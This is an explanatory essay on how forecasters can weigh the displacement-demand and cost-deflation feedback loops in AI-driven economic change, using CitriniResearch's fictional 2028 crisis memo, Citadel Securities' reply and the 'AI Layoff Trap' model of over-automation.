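# How forecasters should weigh competing feedback loops in scenarios of AI-driven economic change

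## The two feedback loops and what it means to weigh them

Economists and investors disagree about what will happen to an economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) does much of the work that people are now paid to do. Much of the disagreement is about two feedback loops, which are chains of cause and effect that return to their starting point. In the displacement-demand loop, firms replace workers with AI, the workers lose their wages and spend less, and firms that sell less try to save money by automating more. In the cost-deflation loop, AI makes goods and services cheaper, buyers can afford more of them, and the extra sales pay for investment that lowers costs again. Both loops can run at the same time, and a single decision by one firm can start both, so a forecaster has to work out how much each contributes and when.

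Many readers first meet these loops in a scenario, a description of a possible future that carries no probability unless its author adds one. In CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028, the displacement-demand loop has pushed US unemployment to 10.2%, and the preface calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (2026) describes the opposite outcome on the same fictional day, with unemployment at 3.1% and the median household's purchasing power up 18% since 2025, almost entirely because prices fell. Both stories are reasonably coherent, but that is very little evidence of how likely either one is.

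A forecast commits its author to more. It names an event, a date and ideally a probability, such as a 5% chance that US unemployment will exceed 10% in June 2028. Once a forecaster has made many such statements, anyone can check their calibration, which is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives each of fifty events a 10% chance should see about five occur. Modellers use the word differently. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines calibration as setting a model's parameters to reflect an actual case. System dynamics is the study of how feedback and delay shape a system's behaviour over time. A model can fit past data closely even when the probabilities people draw from it are poorly calibrated in the forecaster's sense.

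### One firm, two loops

A hypothetical tax-preparation firm employs 20 preparers at $50,000 a year each and finds that AI software can do their work. It lets them go and saves $1 million a year, before the cost of the software.

The displacement-demand loop starts with the preparers' lost pay. How much their spending falls depends on their marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends, which is also a rough guide to how much spending falls when a dollar of income is lost. With an MPC of 0.9 and no new income, the 20 preparers spend $900,000 a year less. One person's spending is another person's income, as Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* puts it, so local restaurants and car dealers earn less. Some of these businesses respond by replacing their own bookkeepers and receptionists with AI. Those workers cut back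 too, and a few stop paying anyone to prepare their taxes, so the firm where the loop began loses business. *The recessionary pressures of generative AI* (Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues, 2024) adds two links. Displaced professionals compete for lower-paid jobs and push down wages there, and people who still have good jobs spend less because they fear losing them.

The cost-deflation loop starts with the same $1 million, which the firm saves. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026), replying to the fictional memo, points out that when production costs fall, prices fall, profit margins widen, or both. If the tax firm lowers its fees, its existing clients have more money left for other things, so their real income (what their pay can buy) rises. New clients may also come in, such as families who used to fill out their own returns. How many come depends on the price elasticity of demand,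 the percentage by which purchases rise when a price falls by one percent. At an elasticity of 2, a 10% cut in fees brings roughly 20% more business, and the firm may need to rehire. At 0.5, the same cut brings about 5%.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market where AI workers compete with people for openings. In the simulation, AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when demand responded weakly to price, and by almost nothing when it responded strongly.

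The last steps of the cost-deflation loop depend on investment. The tax firm buys more software, so its supplier earns more and can pay for more computing power and build better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this process formally. More capable AI raises output, which finances computing that raises capability again. Output in that model can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue, so the loop can run inside the AI industry well before national statistics show much.

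The firm might also leave its fees unchanged and keep the whole saving. Then the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls, and the owners receive what the preparers used to earn. Owners generally spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. Citadel Securities accepts this but adds that profits can still be reinvested, paid out, taxed or spent. Finally, the firm or its competitors might create new kinds of jobs, such as advising clients whose software has flagged something odd. Economists use the term reinstatement for the creation of new tasks for people, which offsets the loss of automated ones.

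### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop amplifies the change that starts it, whether up or down. In a bank account, for example, interest raises the balance, and the higher balance earns more interest. A balancing loop counteracts the change that starts it, as a thermostat does when it turns on the furnace in a cold room. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, whether or not the result is welcome. In *An Introduction to Feedback*, an MIT teaching text, Martin (1997) warns students that nothing is "especially great" about positive feedback.

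Popular writing on AI often gets the terms "positive feedback" and "negative feedback" backwards. The CitriniResearch memo describes "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", and Fortune (2026) repeated the phrase. CitriniResearch means a reinforcing loop with bad results. In the technical sense, a negative feedback loop is itself a brake, so the phrase is a contradiction.

Forecasters can check whether a loop is reinforcing by giving each link a plus if the two things move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions, then multiplying the signs around the loop, as Ford describes. In the displacement-demand loop, better AI means fewer jobs (minus), fewer jobs mean less spending (plus), less spending means more pressure on profits (minus), and more pressure means more investment in AI (plus), which makes AI better (plus). The two minuses multiply to a plus,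 so the loop is reinforcing. The cost-deflation loop is also reinforcing, since better AI lowers costs (minus), lower costs lower prices (plus), lower prices raise sales (minus), and higher sales raise investment (plus), which improves AI (plus).

Both loops are reinforcing, and they share their last link. The cost-deflation loop does not automatically damp the displacement-demand loop. Other forces mostly do that. Citadel Securities describes one in which firms that automate quickly bid up the price of computing power, and stop automating a task once it costs more to run on a computer than to give to a person. Lower interest rates in a slump are another, as are falling wages, which make people cheaper to hire but also cut their spending.

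### How far a loop carries a change

The strength of a reinforcing loop is its loop gain, written *g*: how much further change one unit of change causes after one trip round the loop. Suppose spending falls by 1 and the layoffs that follow take away another 0.5. Then *g* is 0.5. The next trip takes away 0.25, the one after that 0.125, and so on. The total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

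which holds as long as *g* is between 0 and 1. With *g* = 0.5 an initial change of 1 ends as 2. With *g* = 0.9 it ends as 10. This expression is the multiplier. A reinforcing loop with a gain below 1 makes a change bigger and then levels off, and Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review written for Earth scientists, calls it a misconception that positive feedback must run away. At a gain of 1 or more the sum has no limit. Real systems do not grow without limit, so in that case, Roe argues, some process missing from the model must eventually step in. (Readers who go to Roe's paper should know that he calls *g* the "feedback factor" and keeps "gain" for the whole multiplier.)

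A balancing response enters the same sum with the opposite sign. If each unit of change sets off a response that cancels *b* units, the total becomes 1/(1 − *g* + *b*). With *g* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, the total is 1/0.5, or 2, compared with 10 without the balancing response. A scenario that describes a reinforcing loop but leaves out even a fairly modest balancing response can therefore be wrong by a large factor, even if it gets every link in the loop right.

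Leaving out a second reinforcing loop is just as serious a mistake. Roe gives an example with two loops that, taken singly, multiply a change by 1.5 and by 2. Their gains are 1/3 and 1/2, and because gains add, the combined multiplier is 1/(1 − 5/6), or 6. Adding the separate increases of 0.5 and 1 would give only 2.5. If one analyst studied only household spending and another only bank lending, each could correctly report a mild effect from their own loop while the economy was heading for something much worse.

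The formula also shows that uncertainty about the gain matters more as the gain approaches 1. If a forecaster knows the gain to within 0.05, a central estimate of 0.5 puts the multiplier between about 1.8 and 2.2, which is good enough for most purposes. A central estimate of 0.9 puts it between about 6.7 and 20, and that range extends further above the central figure of 10 than below it. Forecasts about strongly reinforcing systems should therefore have wide ranges with a long tail on the extreme side.

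### Why a strong loop does not settle the direction

The multiplier enlarges an initial change in spending but doesn't determine whether spending rises or falls. That depends on the net first effect, which is the spending AI adds minus the spending it removes, before any feedback.

In the tax firm example, the layoffs remove 9 of spending, measured in units of $100,000 at the old prices so that a lower fee counts as extra purchases. The amount that comes back is *x*. If the firm passes 6 of its saving of 10 on to clients, who spend 90% of it, and keeps 4 as profit, of which the owners spend 40%, then *x* is 5.4 + 1.6 = 7 and the net first effect is −2. If the firm and its suppliers also borrow 4 to expand, *x* is 11 and the net first effect is +2. With a gain of 0.5, the same loop doubles these effects to −4 and +4.

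| Case | Spending removed | Spending returned | Net first effect | End result, *g* = 0.5 | End result, *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cuts and spent profits only | 9 | 7 | −2 | −4 | −20 |
| The same, plus borrowing to expand | 9 | 11 | +2 | +4 | +20 |
| No borrowing, but the preparers replace 30% of their lost pay | 6.3 | 7 | +0.7 | +1.4 | +7 |

The firm saved only 10, so *x* can exceed 10 only if someone borrows or draws on accumulated wealth to spend more than that. The optimistic case therefore depends heavily on how much investment AI sets off.

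The third row changes the amount of spending lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, write the spending lost per automated task as λ(1 − η)*w*, where *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's goods, and η is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace. They use η = 0.3 for illustration. For the tax preparers, with 0.9 in place of λ, that value turns a small slump into a small expansion. If displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs, η exceeds 1 and the loss becomes a gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this is usual, because workers in past episodes had large and lasting earnings losses.

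In this simple case, the loop determines the size of the outcome and the net first effect determines its sign. The case assumes that everything is linear, so that doubling the first push doubles the result. Real economies may not be linear. Occhipinti and colleagues propose a threshold: modest use of AI lowers prices, raises real incomes and creates jobs, but beyond some ratio of AI to labour the self-reinforcing slump takes over. This is a hypothesis, which they illustrate with a stylised curve, and they don't estimate where the threshold lies. If they are right, evidence from early, light adoption could show the wrong sign for later, heavy adoption.

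### What a forecaster has to estimate

Forecasters need three quantities besides a correct prediction of the technology, because the same AI can produce any row of the table. The first is the net first effect, which depends on how many people lose work and how quickly they find more, how firms divide their savings between prices and profits, and how much new investment follows. Because this effect is the difference between two large amounts, a small error in either can flip its sign. In the table, it has opposite signs for a return of 8 and a return of 10.

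The next quantity to estimate is the gain, net of any brakes. It depends partly on the same inputs as the first effect, because the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of people who lose work affects both. An analyst who revises one estimate should usually revise the other.

The remaining quantity is the delay on each link, the time between a cause and its effect. *Places to Intervene in a System* (Meadows, 1999) ranks the points where people can change how a system behaves, and it lists the length of delays separately from the strength of balancing loops and the gain of reinforcing ones. Delays matter partly because a balancing loop that responds late can overshoot, as a glossary on MIT OpenCourseWare notes. The gain affects timing too. In Roe's model, the factor 1/(1 − *g*) multiplies both a change and the time the system needs to settle, so settling takes five times as long with a gain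 of 0.9 as with a gain of 0.5. The two sides of the first effect can also arrive at different times. If the tax firm's layoffs cut spending this year and its lower fees and new investment arrive two years later, the case that ends at +4 starts with a slump.

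## Narrative scenarios: the 2028 crisis memo and the reply to it

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028, adds dates, company names and dollar amounts to the displacement-demand loop, so readers can check each link. CitriniResearch, a research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, published it on 22 February 2026. The idea came from Alap Shah, who runs an AI company. The social media post that launched the memo got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios. Frank Flight published a reply for Citadel Securities two days after the memo came out.

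The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, separates the memo's claim about which jobs and companies AI will disrupt from its claim about what the disruption does to the economy as a whole. Most of the economists who replied were willing to entertain the first claim but rejected the second.

### The chain from layoffs to mortgages

The story begins with business software. By late 2025, AI coding tools let one competent developer copy the core of a mid-sized product in weeks. Corporate customers use this as a threat when they renew their contracts, and one gets 30% off. ServiceNow, a real company that charges for its software per user, also loses revenue because clients that cut 15% of their staff cancel 15% of their licences. It lays off 15% of its own people and spends the savings on AI. In CitriniResearch's account, the loop closes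 because the companies that AI hurts most become its most aggressive buyers.

In the memo, AI agents that shop on people's behalf cause the next round of losses. They compare insurance policies every year, so insurers lose what they used to earn from customers who renewed without comparing. They push the commission of a home buyer's agent from 2.5–3% of the price to under 1%, and they route payments around the 2–3% fee on card purchases. Dozens of new delivery apps undercut DoorDash and pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to the driver. Barro, who writes the newsletter *Very Serious*, objects that someone must benefit from these savings. If competition wipes out DoorDash's margin, some mix of customers, drivers and restaurant owners gets the money and can spend it. This part of the memo describes the cost-deflation loop but covers only the people who lose from it.

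The lost pay then hurts the wider economy. In the memo, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary consumer spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber at $45,000, and enough people do the same to push down existing drivers' wages. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they lose them. High earners live on their savings for two or three quarters, so the decline appears late in official data. By the second quarter of 2027, real GDP has shrunk for two quarters in a row.

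After that the damage moves into finance. Private credit, or lending by investment funds instead of banks, has grown to more than $2.5 trillion, and the funds have lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that subscription revenue would last. In September 2027 lenders mark a $5 billion loan to the customer-service company Zendesk down to 58 cents on the dollar. The firms that made such loans had also bought life insurers and invested policyholders' savings in the same debt. Regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital just as nobody wants to supply it, and markets crash in November 2027. Finally, the damage threatens the $13 trillion US mortgage market, because borrowers with excellent credit records can no longer count on their salaries. By June 2028 in the scenario, San Francisco home prices are down 11% over the year, but mortgage delinquencies remain well below 2008 levels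 and a mortgage crisis is still only a fear.

In the memo's scenario for June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak, and the labour share is 46%, down from 56% in 2024. Federal tax receipts are 12% below projections, and Congress is arguing over two rescue bills.

### Where one firm's savings go

CitriniResearch uses a single firm to explain why a slump in consumer spending doesn't stop the AI boom. The firm used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The example explains how AI suppliers can keep growing while their customers shrink. But the firm's combined spending on staff and AI has fallen from $105 million to $90 million, and the memo doesn't cover what happens to the $15 million saved.

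The staff have lost $30 million in pay. With the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of 0.9 used earlier for the tax preparers, they spend $27 million less. Suppose the AI supplier spends all of the extra $15 million it has received on chips, electricity, buildings and wages. To keep total spending from falling, somebody would then have to spend at least $12 million, or 80%, of the firm's $15 million saving.

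If the firm passes the whole saving on in lower prices and its customers spend 90% of it, they add $13.5 million and total spending rises slightly. If the firm keeps the saving and its owners spend 40%, they add $6 million and total spending falls by $6 million. If, in that second case, an AI supplier borrows another $10 million to build data centres, total spending rises instead. Some of the supplier's money goes to chipmakers abroad, which supports spending in Taiwan, one of the few winners in the memo, much more than in the United States.

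Elsewhere CitriniResearch writes that "every dollar saved on headcount" went into AI, but in its own example only half did. If all $30 million saved had gone to AI suppliers who then spent it domestically, their spending would have more than replaced the $27 million the workers stopped spending. So the memo's collapse in demand depends on some of the savings going unspent, and CitriniResearch doesn't explain who is holding them.

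The economist Brian Albrecht makes the same complaint about the whole economy in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026). He points out that a fall in the labour share from 56% to 46% moves income to the owners of capital. Owners consume some of it and save the rest, and those savings finance investment, such as the hundreds of billions that go into data centres in the memo.

He is right about where the income goes, but AI investment in the memo grows too little to make up for the lost consumption. In the memo, the largest data-centre operators spend $150–200 billion a quarter in 2027, or $600–800 billion a year. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion for 2026. The two figures may not cover the same companies, but AI investment in the memo appears to hardly grow. Ten points of GDP, on Albrecht's figure of $28 trillion for US output, is $2.8 trillion a year. If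 workers spend 90% of extra income and owners 40%, moving that much from workers to owners cuts consumption by $1.4 trillion, while AI investment rises by perhaps $150 billion. Even if owners spent 65%, the cut would be $700 billion. Price cuts, government deficits or other kinds of investment could fill the gap.

### Adoption and the price of computing

Flight's first objection is about speed. AI may help to improve itself, he argues, but "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". New technologies have usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. He cites the Real-Time Population Survey of US adults, in which the share of people who use generative AI at work every day looked stable. Job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier.

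Others raised the same doubt. Anil Kashyap, a finance professor on the expert panel of the University of Chicago's Clark Center, thought the memo had large organisations responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible" (Kent Clark Center, *A New Kind of AI Worry*). Albrecht notes that a hospital can't replace its nurses during a mid-year budget review. Even Shah told reporters that the "software business won't erode overnight" (ThinkAdvisor, *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore*, 2026).

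Flight's data support his reply less than his general point does. CitriniResearch says at the end of the memo that the loops have not yet begun, and the layoffs in its scenario reach the official statistics only after a delay, so stable figures from February 2026 fit the memo as well as the reply. The survey also counts people who use AI, so it would miss a change in which the same number of engineers each start to supervise many AI agents, which is closer to what the memo describes. The stable numbers are evidence against a fast start, but not very strong evidence.

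His second objection is that the rising price of computing will act as the brake described earlier. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answers that the cost of running a language model has been falling about tenfold a year per token (the small chunk of text that models read and write). He concedes that the cost per task falls more slowly, because newer models use more tokens for each task.

In the memo, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so this brake would have to raise the agent's price 75-fold before the manager became cheaper. But Flight thinks that replacing white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing than people now use, and nobody could buy that much at today's prices. The brake therefore probably matters most in the early years, which the memo covers, before suppliers have built the extra capacity.

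### What the national accounts rule out

The reply's best-known argument rests on an identity, a statement that is true by definition. A country's output equals total spending on it, which is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise too. Flight writes that a scenario in which productivity surges and total demand collapses "while measured output rises" violates this identity.

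CitriniResearch uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy". No such output exists because, as Albrecht points out, every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone.

But most of the story doesn't depend on the phrase. In the memo's 2026, GDP grows while wages stagnate because companies put record profits into AI computing, so investment rises and the accounts balance. By mid-2027 real GDP is falling along with consumption, as in an ordinary recession, which violates no accounting identity. Output per hour can still surge in such a year. If hours worked fall by 6% and output falls by 2%, productivity rises by about 4%. The one passage that is hard to defend is the claim, set in June 2028, that "the output is still there" in the middle of a slump.

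The identity also holds throughout a slump, so it can't rule one out. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which households buy 80 and firms invest 20. Then 10 of income moves from workers to owners, and household spending drops to 75. Firms keep producing 100 for a while, and the unsold 5 piles up in warehouses. The accounts count unsold goods as investment in inventories, so they record 75 of consumption and 25 of investment, which still adds up to 100. Firms with full warehouses then cut production and jobs, and output falls until it matches what people want to buy. Output need not fall if somebody decides to spend the missing 5 before firms cut back.

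Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century over whether an economy can produce more than people will buy. David Ricardo held that production creates its own demand, while Thomas Malthus feared a "general glut". The Economist's *A viral research note on AI gets its economics wrong* (2026) sides with John Maynard Keynes, who showed that a glut is possible if people hoard the money they earn. The article finds this unlikely with AI, because AI companies badly need cash to build data centres. If they did hoard, GDP would fall. The article treats that as a contradiction in the memo, but the memo describes something close to it in 2027.

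Falling prices are the other reason to doubt a glut. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that a flood of goods must push prices down until most people can afford a lot of them, since otherwise the AI companies would have no revenue. Lower prices also make people's savings worth more, and the central bank can add money. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes how this could fail. If most people can't afford what firms make, and the few who can afford it already have all they want, firms cut production and investment. Etzioni shares this worry. Flight relies on the opposite assumption, that human wants keep expanding, and cites Keynes's 1930 prediction of a fifteen-hour week, which failed because people chose to consume more.

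Krugman argues in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that lower prices raise the real incomes of everyone AI hasn't displaced, and that those people spend more. He allows one exception. AI could still cause a recession if the losers carried so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. Krugman sees no evidence of that, but the second half of the memo is almost entirely about debt, and falling prices don't reduce payments that are fixed in dollars. A mortgage payment of $3,000 a month takes a fifth of a $180,000 salary and four-fifths of a $45,000 one.

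The memo's claims about software loans, insurers and mortgages hold up best against its critics' economic arguments, though they seem secondary to its main feedback loop. Whether these channels could produce the crisis it describes depends on how much debt the people most exposed to AI owe. CitriniResearch gives the size of the whole mortgage market but doesn't estimate how much of that debt those people owe.

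### Flight's five conditions

Flight writes that AI would cause a sustained fall in demand only if adoption sped up markedly, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments offered no fiscal response, new investment absorbed almost none of the gains, and computing grew without constraint. When the conditions are listed this way, the memo's scenario looks close to impossible.

Flight's conditions are stricter than the kind of slump in the memo requires. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009 without machines replacing nearly all labour. A recession needs only a fall in some people's spending that nobody else makes up in time. In the single-firm example, total spending fell when 30% of the payroll was cut, even though the AI supplier spent every dollar it received. A slump can therefore happen despite heavy investment and a government response, if the investment is too small to make up the lost spending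 and the response comes too late. Forecasters would do better to treat Flight's conditions as quantities they can estimate, each of which makes a slump more or less likely as it changes.

The memo covers a little over two years, while Flight's argument is mainly about a sustained collapse. Both could be right if the economy had a bad 2027 and recovered after Congress acted.

The memo is weakest on government response. Axios singles out its assumption that Washington would take no aggressive action while unemployment rose. CitriniResearch anticipates this objection, arguing that interest-rate cuts can't change the fact that an AI agent does a product manager's job for $200 a month. Rate cuts can't change that, but cheaper borrowing or cheques to households could hold up total spending even if no product manager were ever hired again. In the memo's scenario, the government is already losing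 tax revenue while it pays out more in benefits, which props up spending before either rescue bill passes.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst and one of the memo's defenders, suggested the Engels' pause as a historical parallel. During this period in industrialising Britain, output per person rose while wages stagnated. The parallel supports a falling labour share but not a collapse in output, which kept growing throughout.

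### The market reaction and the authors' interests

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1% to 6,837.75, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7% and the Nasdaq fell 1.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, software firms threatened by the memo's scenario, each lost more than 9%, according to Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

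It is hard to tell how large a part the memo played in the sell-off. President Trump had just announced a plan to raise global tariffs to 15%, which CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* cited alongside AI as a reason for the fall. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) notes that IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, after Anthropic announced that its AI tools could handle Cobol, the old programming language at the core of IBM's legacy business. The investment firms KKR and Blackstone lost 7–8%, but *Stock Market Update*, from the financial news service Briefing.com, traces their slide to the previous week, when the private-credit firm Blue Owl was reported to be limiting withdrawals. On Tuesday the S&P 500 regained nearly three-quarters of its loss after the chipmaker AMD announced a large deal with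 Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

The share-price falls are weak evidence for the memo's economics. If AI agents competed away the profits of payment and delivery companies, those companies' shares would fall in a boom as well as in a slump, because the lost profits would go to their customers. Smith also doubts that professional analysts learned anything new from a blog post, and suspects that traders who had read it simply sold the companies it named. The Clark Center asked its finance panel whether an AI productivity boom would substantially lower the value of firms with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 10% agreed, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain.

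Both firms had something to gain from the argument. Oninvest reports that CitriniResearch sells research subscriptions on Substack, where it has more than 119,000 subscribers, and advertises a portfolio gain of more than 200% since 2023. According to a brief item from GMT8 Press, the firm said it had not bet against the companies it named, but this is weak evidence either way. Shah runs the AI firm Littlebird, is an executive at Lotus Technology Management and used to work at Citadel. He told reporters that the essay was meant to "galvanize folks a little bit".

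Citadel Securities is a market maker, a firm that earns money by standing ready to buy and sell. It wrote its reply for institutional clients, who trade the shares that had just fallen. According to the legal notice, the reply is not investment research, which places it outside the US and European rules for such research.

### Sizes, delays and odds

The memo is useful to forecasters mainly because it lays out a chain of specific links, such as the one from software loans to life insurers, that someone who studied only jobs or only spending might never think to check. Noahpinion points out that the memo lacks an explicit macroeconomic model, so readers can't see the assumptions that make the economy crash.

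| Link in the memo | Size given | Delay given | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves, firms cut staff | 15% at one firm, 30% of payroll at another | Months | Share of all firms that do this |
| Layoffs cut spending | 2% fewer white-collar jobs, 3–4% less discretionary spending | Two to three quarters | Spending by those who gain |
| Weaker sales lead to more automation | None | None | Further jobs cut for each 1% of lost sales |
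| Software loans fail, insurers lose | A $5 billion loan at 58 cents on the dollar | About a year and a half after the first layoffs | Total losses, and insurers' capital |
| Lost pay reaches mortgages | $13 trillion market | Not complete by June 2028 | Debt owed by exposed workers |

CitriniResearch's memo gives a size for only one complete link in its feedback loop, from white-collar job losses to discretionary spending. In its scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. If 2% of white-collar workers stopped all discretionary purchases, and white-collar workers account for 75% of such spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. The rest must come from layoffs among the very highest earners, or from workers who keep their jobs but spend less out of fear. CitriniResearch describes both but doesn't say how much each contributes.

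At the middle of that range, each 1% of white-collar jobs lost removes 1.75% of discretionary spending. The loop gain is 1.75 times the number missing from the table's third row, the percentage of white-collar jobs that firms cut for each 1% of lost spending. The memo never gives this number. If it is 0.3%, the gain is about 0.5 and the loop roughly doubles the initial layoffs. At 0.5%, the gain is nearly 0.9 and the loop multiplies them by 8. At about 0.57%, the gain reaches 1 and the memo's central claim of a "feedback loop with no natural brake" becomes accurate.

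Delays limit the loop as well. If savings cushion spending for two or three quarters and firms take another quarter or two to react, each cycle takes about a year. That leaves time for two full cycles between the first layoffs in early 2026 and June 2028. Even with a gain of 1, the earliest layoffs would only triple by then, and later ones would have less time to grow. Unemployment was 4.28% when Flight wrote, so the memo's scenario requires a rise of about 6 percentage points. At least 2 of those points would have to come directly from automation, or more than 3 at a gain of 0.5. Financial losses could speed up the loop, because markets can reprice a loan in a day. Without them, the 2028 date depends more on how fast firms adopt AI than on how strong the feedback is, which makes adoption the most important part of Flight's reply.

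Neither document gives a probability. The memo's preface mentions "left tail risks" (unlikely, very bad outcomes) and expresses certainty that some of the events described won't happen. Each added episode makes the story more vivid but the full sequence less likely, because every episode has to occur. Some episodes could also happen without the others. Software loans could fail on a large scale while mortgages held up, or layoffs could spread without a financial crisis, and each of those outcomes is more probable than the memo's full sequence.

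## Economic models in which lost wages shrink the economy

The 2028 memo has no explicit macroeconomic model. Other economists have written models, some well before the memo, in which automation harms the wider economy by reducing workers' wages. Most are demand-determined, meaning that output equals what people choose to buy, and machines stand idle when people buy less. In supply-determined models, output equals what the economy can produce, and automation usually raises it. A model can't show that a slump will happen, but its equations show how large each effect must be to cause one.

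### Why firms automate too much

Firms in the memo cut staff because they are struggling. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms can automate too much even when they are under no pressure and know the consequences, because each firm keeps all the wages it saves but loses only a small part of the spending its layoffs destroy.

They model an industry of *N* identical firms. A person does a task for a wage *w* and AI does it for *c*, so each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. It also removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* of spending from the industry, where, as before, λ is the share of pay spent on the industry's goods and η the share of lost pay that workers recover. Automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. A firm that has automated a share α of its tasks pays an integration cost of *k*α to automate the next one. The firms sell everything they make and split the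 industry's revenue equally. Compared with an industry that uses no AI, each firm's profit per task changes by

*s*α − *k*α²/2 − ℓᾱ

where ᾱ is the average share of tasks automated across all the firms.

Suppose one firm automates a little more. It gets the whole saving, but the industry average rises by only 1/*N* as much as the firm's own share, so the firm loses ℓ/*N* while the industry loses ℓ. Its rivals bear the rest. The firm keeps automating until the integration cost *k*α has risen to *s* − ℓ/*N*, which gives

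α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If all the firms decided together, the average would move one for one with their common choice, so they would count all of ℓ and stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. When they decide separately, they exceed this level by ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. The excess is zero for a monopolist and approaches ℓ/*k* as the number of firms grows.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.30, λ = 0.5, η = 0.30 and *k* = 1. The saving *s* is then 0.70 and the lost spending ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Firms acting together would automate 35% of tasks, while very many firms acting separately would automate 70%.

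| Number of firms | Lost spending each firm counts, per task | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 35% | +0.061 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 52.5% | +0.046 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 66.5% | +0.012 |
| Very many | 0 | 70% | 0 |

In the last row, the firms gain nothing, because they save 0.49 per task in wages, spend half of that on integration and lose the other half in sales. Workers' combined income, including the lost wages they replace, falls by 49%. It would have fallen by about 25% if the firms had chosen together to maximize their joint profits, even with no weight given to workers.

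The factor of two depends heavily on λ. A value of 0.5 suits a single industry, since workers spend the rest of their pay elsewhere. For the whole economy, λ would be closer to 0.9, and firms acting together would then automate only 7% of tasks, a tenth of what they automate when acting separately. If displaced workers replaced all their lost pay (η = 1), firms would not automate too much. If they moved into better-paid jobs (η > 1), firms would automate too little.

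### What the trap leaves out

Over-automation can hurt workers without reducing real GDP. In the basic version of the model, a task yields one unit of output whether a person or AI does it, so the industry makes as much as before. Wages stay fixed. People spend less money, so the price falls until the same quantity of goods sells. Workers end up with fewer goods, while buyers whose income comes from elsewhere end up with more.

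The model also contains only part of the displacement-demand loop. The formula for α has no term for the level of sales, so losing customers does not make a firm automate more. The number missing from the memo, the further jobs that firms cut for each 1% of lost sales, is therefore zero in this model. In one extension, AI produces more per task than a worker does, and firms automate partly to take sales from their rivals. In the formula for that case, weaker spending reduces automation because there is less revenue to take. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore give a good reason to expect a large initial loss of spending, but their model is no evidence that this loss then causes further losses.

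Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether other forces would remove the excess automation. Falling wages reduce it, because they lower both the saving from automation and the spending lost with each layoff. Spending by owners also helps, since each automated task adds *s* to profits. If integration costs nothing, total spending stops falling once owners spend a fraction ℓ/*s* of their profits on the industry's goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners would spend this much, and owners cannot do so if ℓ is larger than *s*, because the fraction exceeds 1. In the paper's own illustration, however, the fraction is 0.35/0.70, or one half. That is a large share to spend on one industry's goods, but less so if spending on goods from the rest of the economy also counts. With integration costs, firms still automate more than is jointly best even when owners spend this much, which is another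 reason to treat over-automation and a slump as separate questions.

The remedy they derive is a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) on each automated task, about 0.35 of the wage in the example. A universal basic income would leave automation unchanged in their model, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales however much the firm automates. Their suggested warning sign, falling profits in an industry during mass AI layoffs, is probably more useful to forecasters. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so such a fall would be hard to explain without something like this trap.

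### When lower spending means lower output

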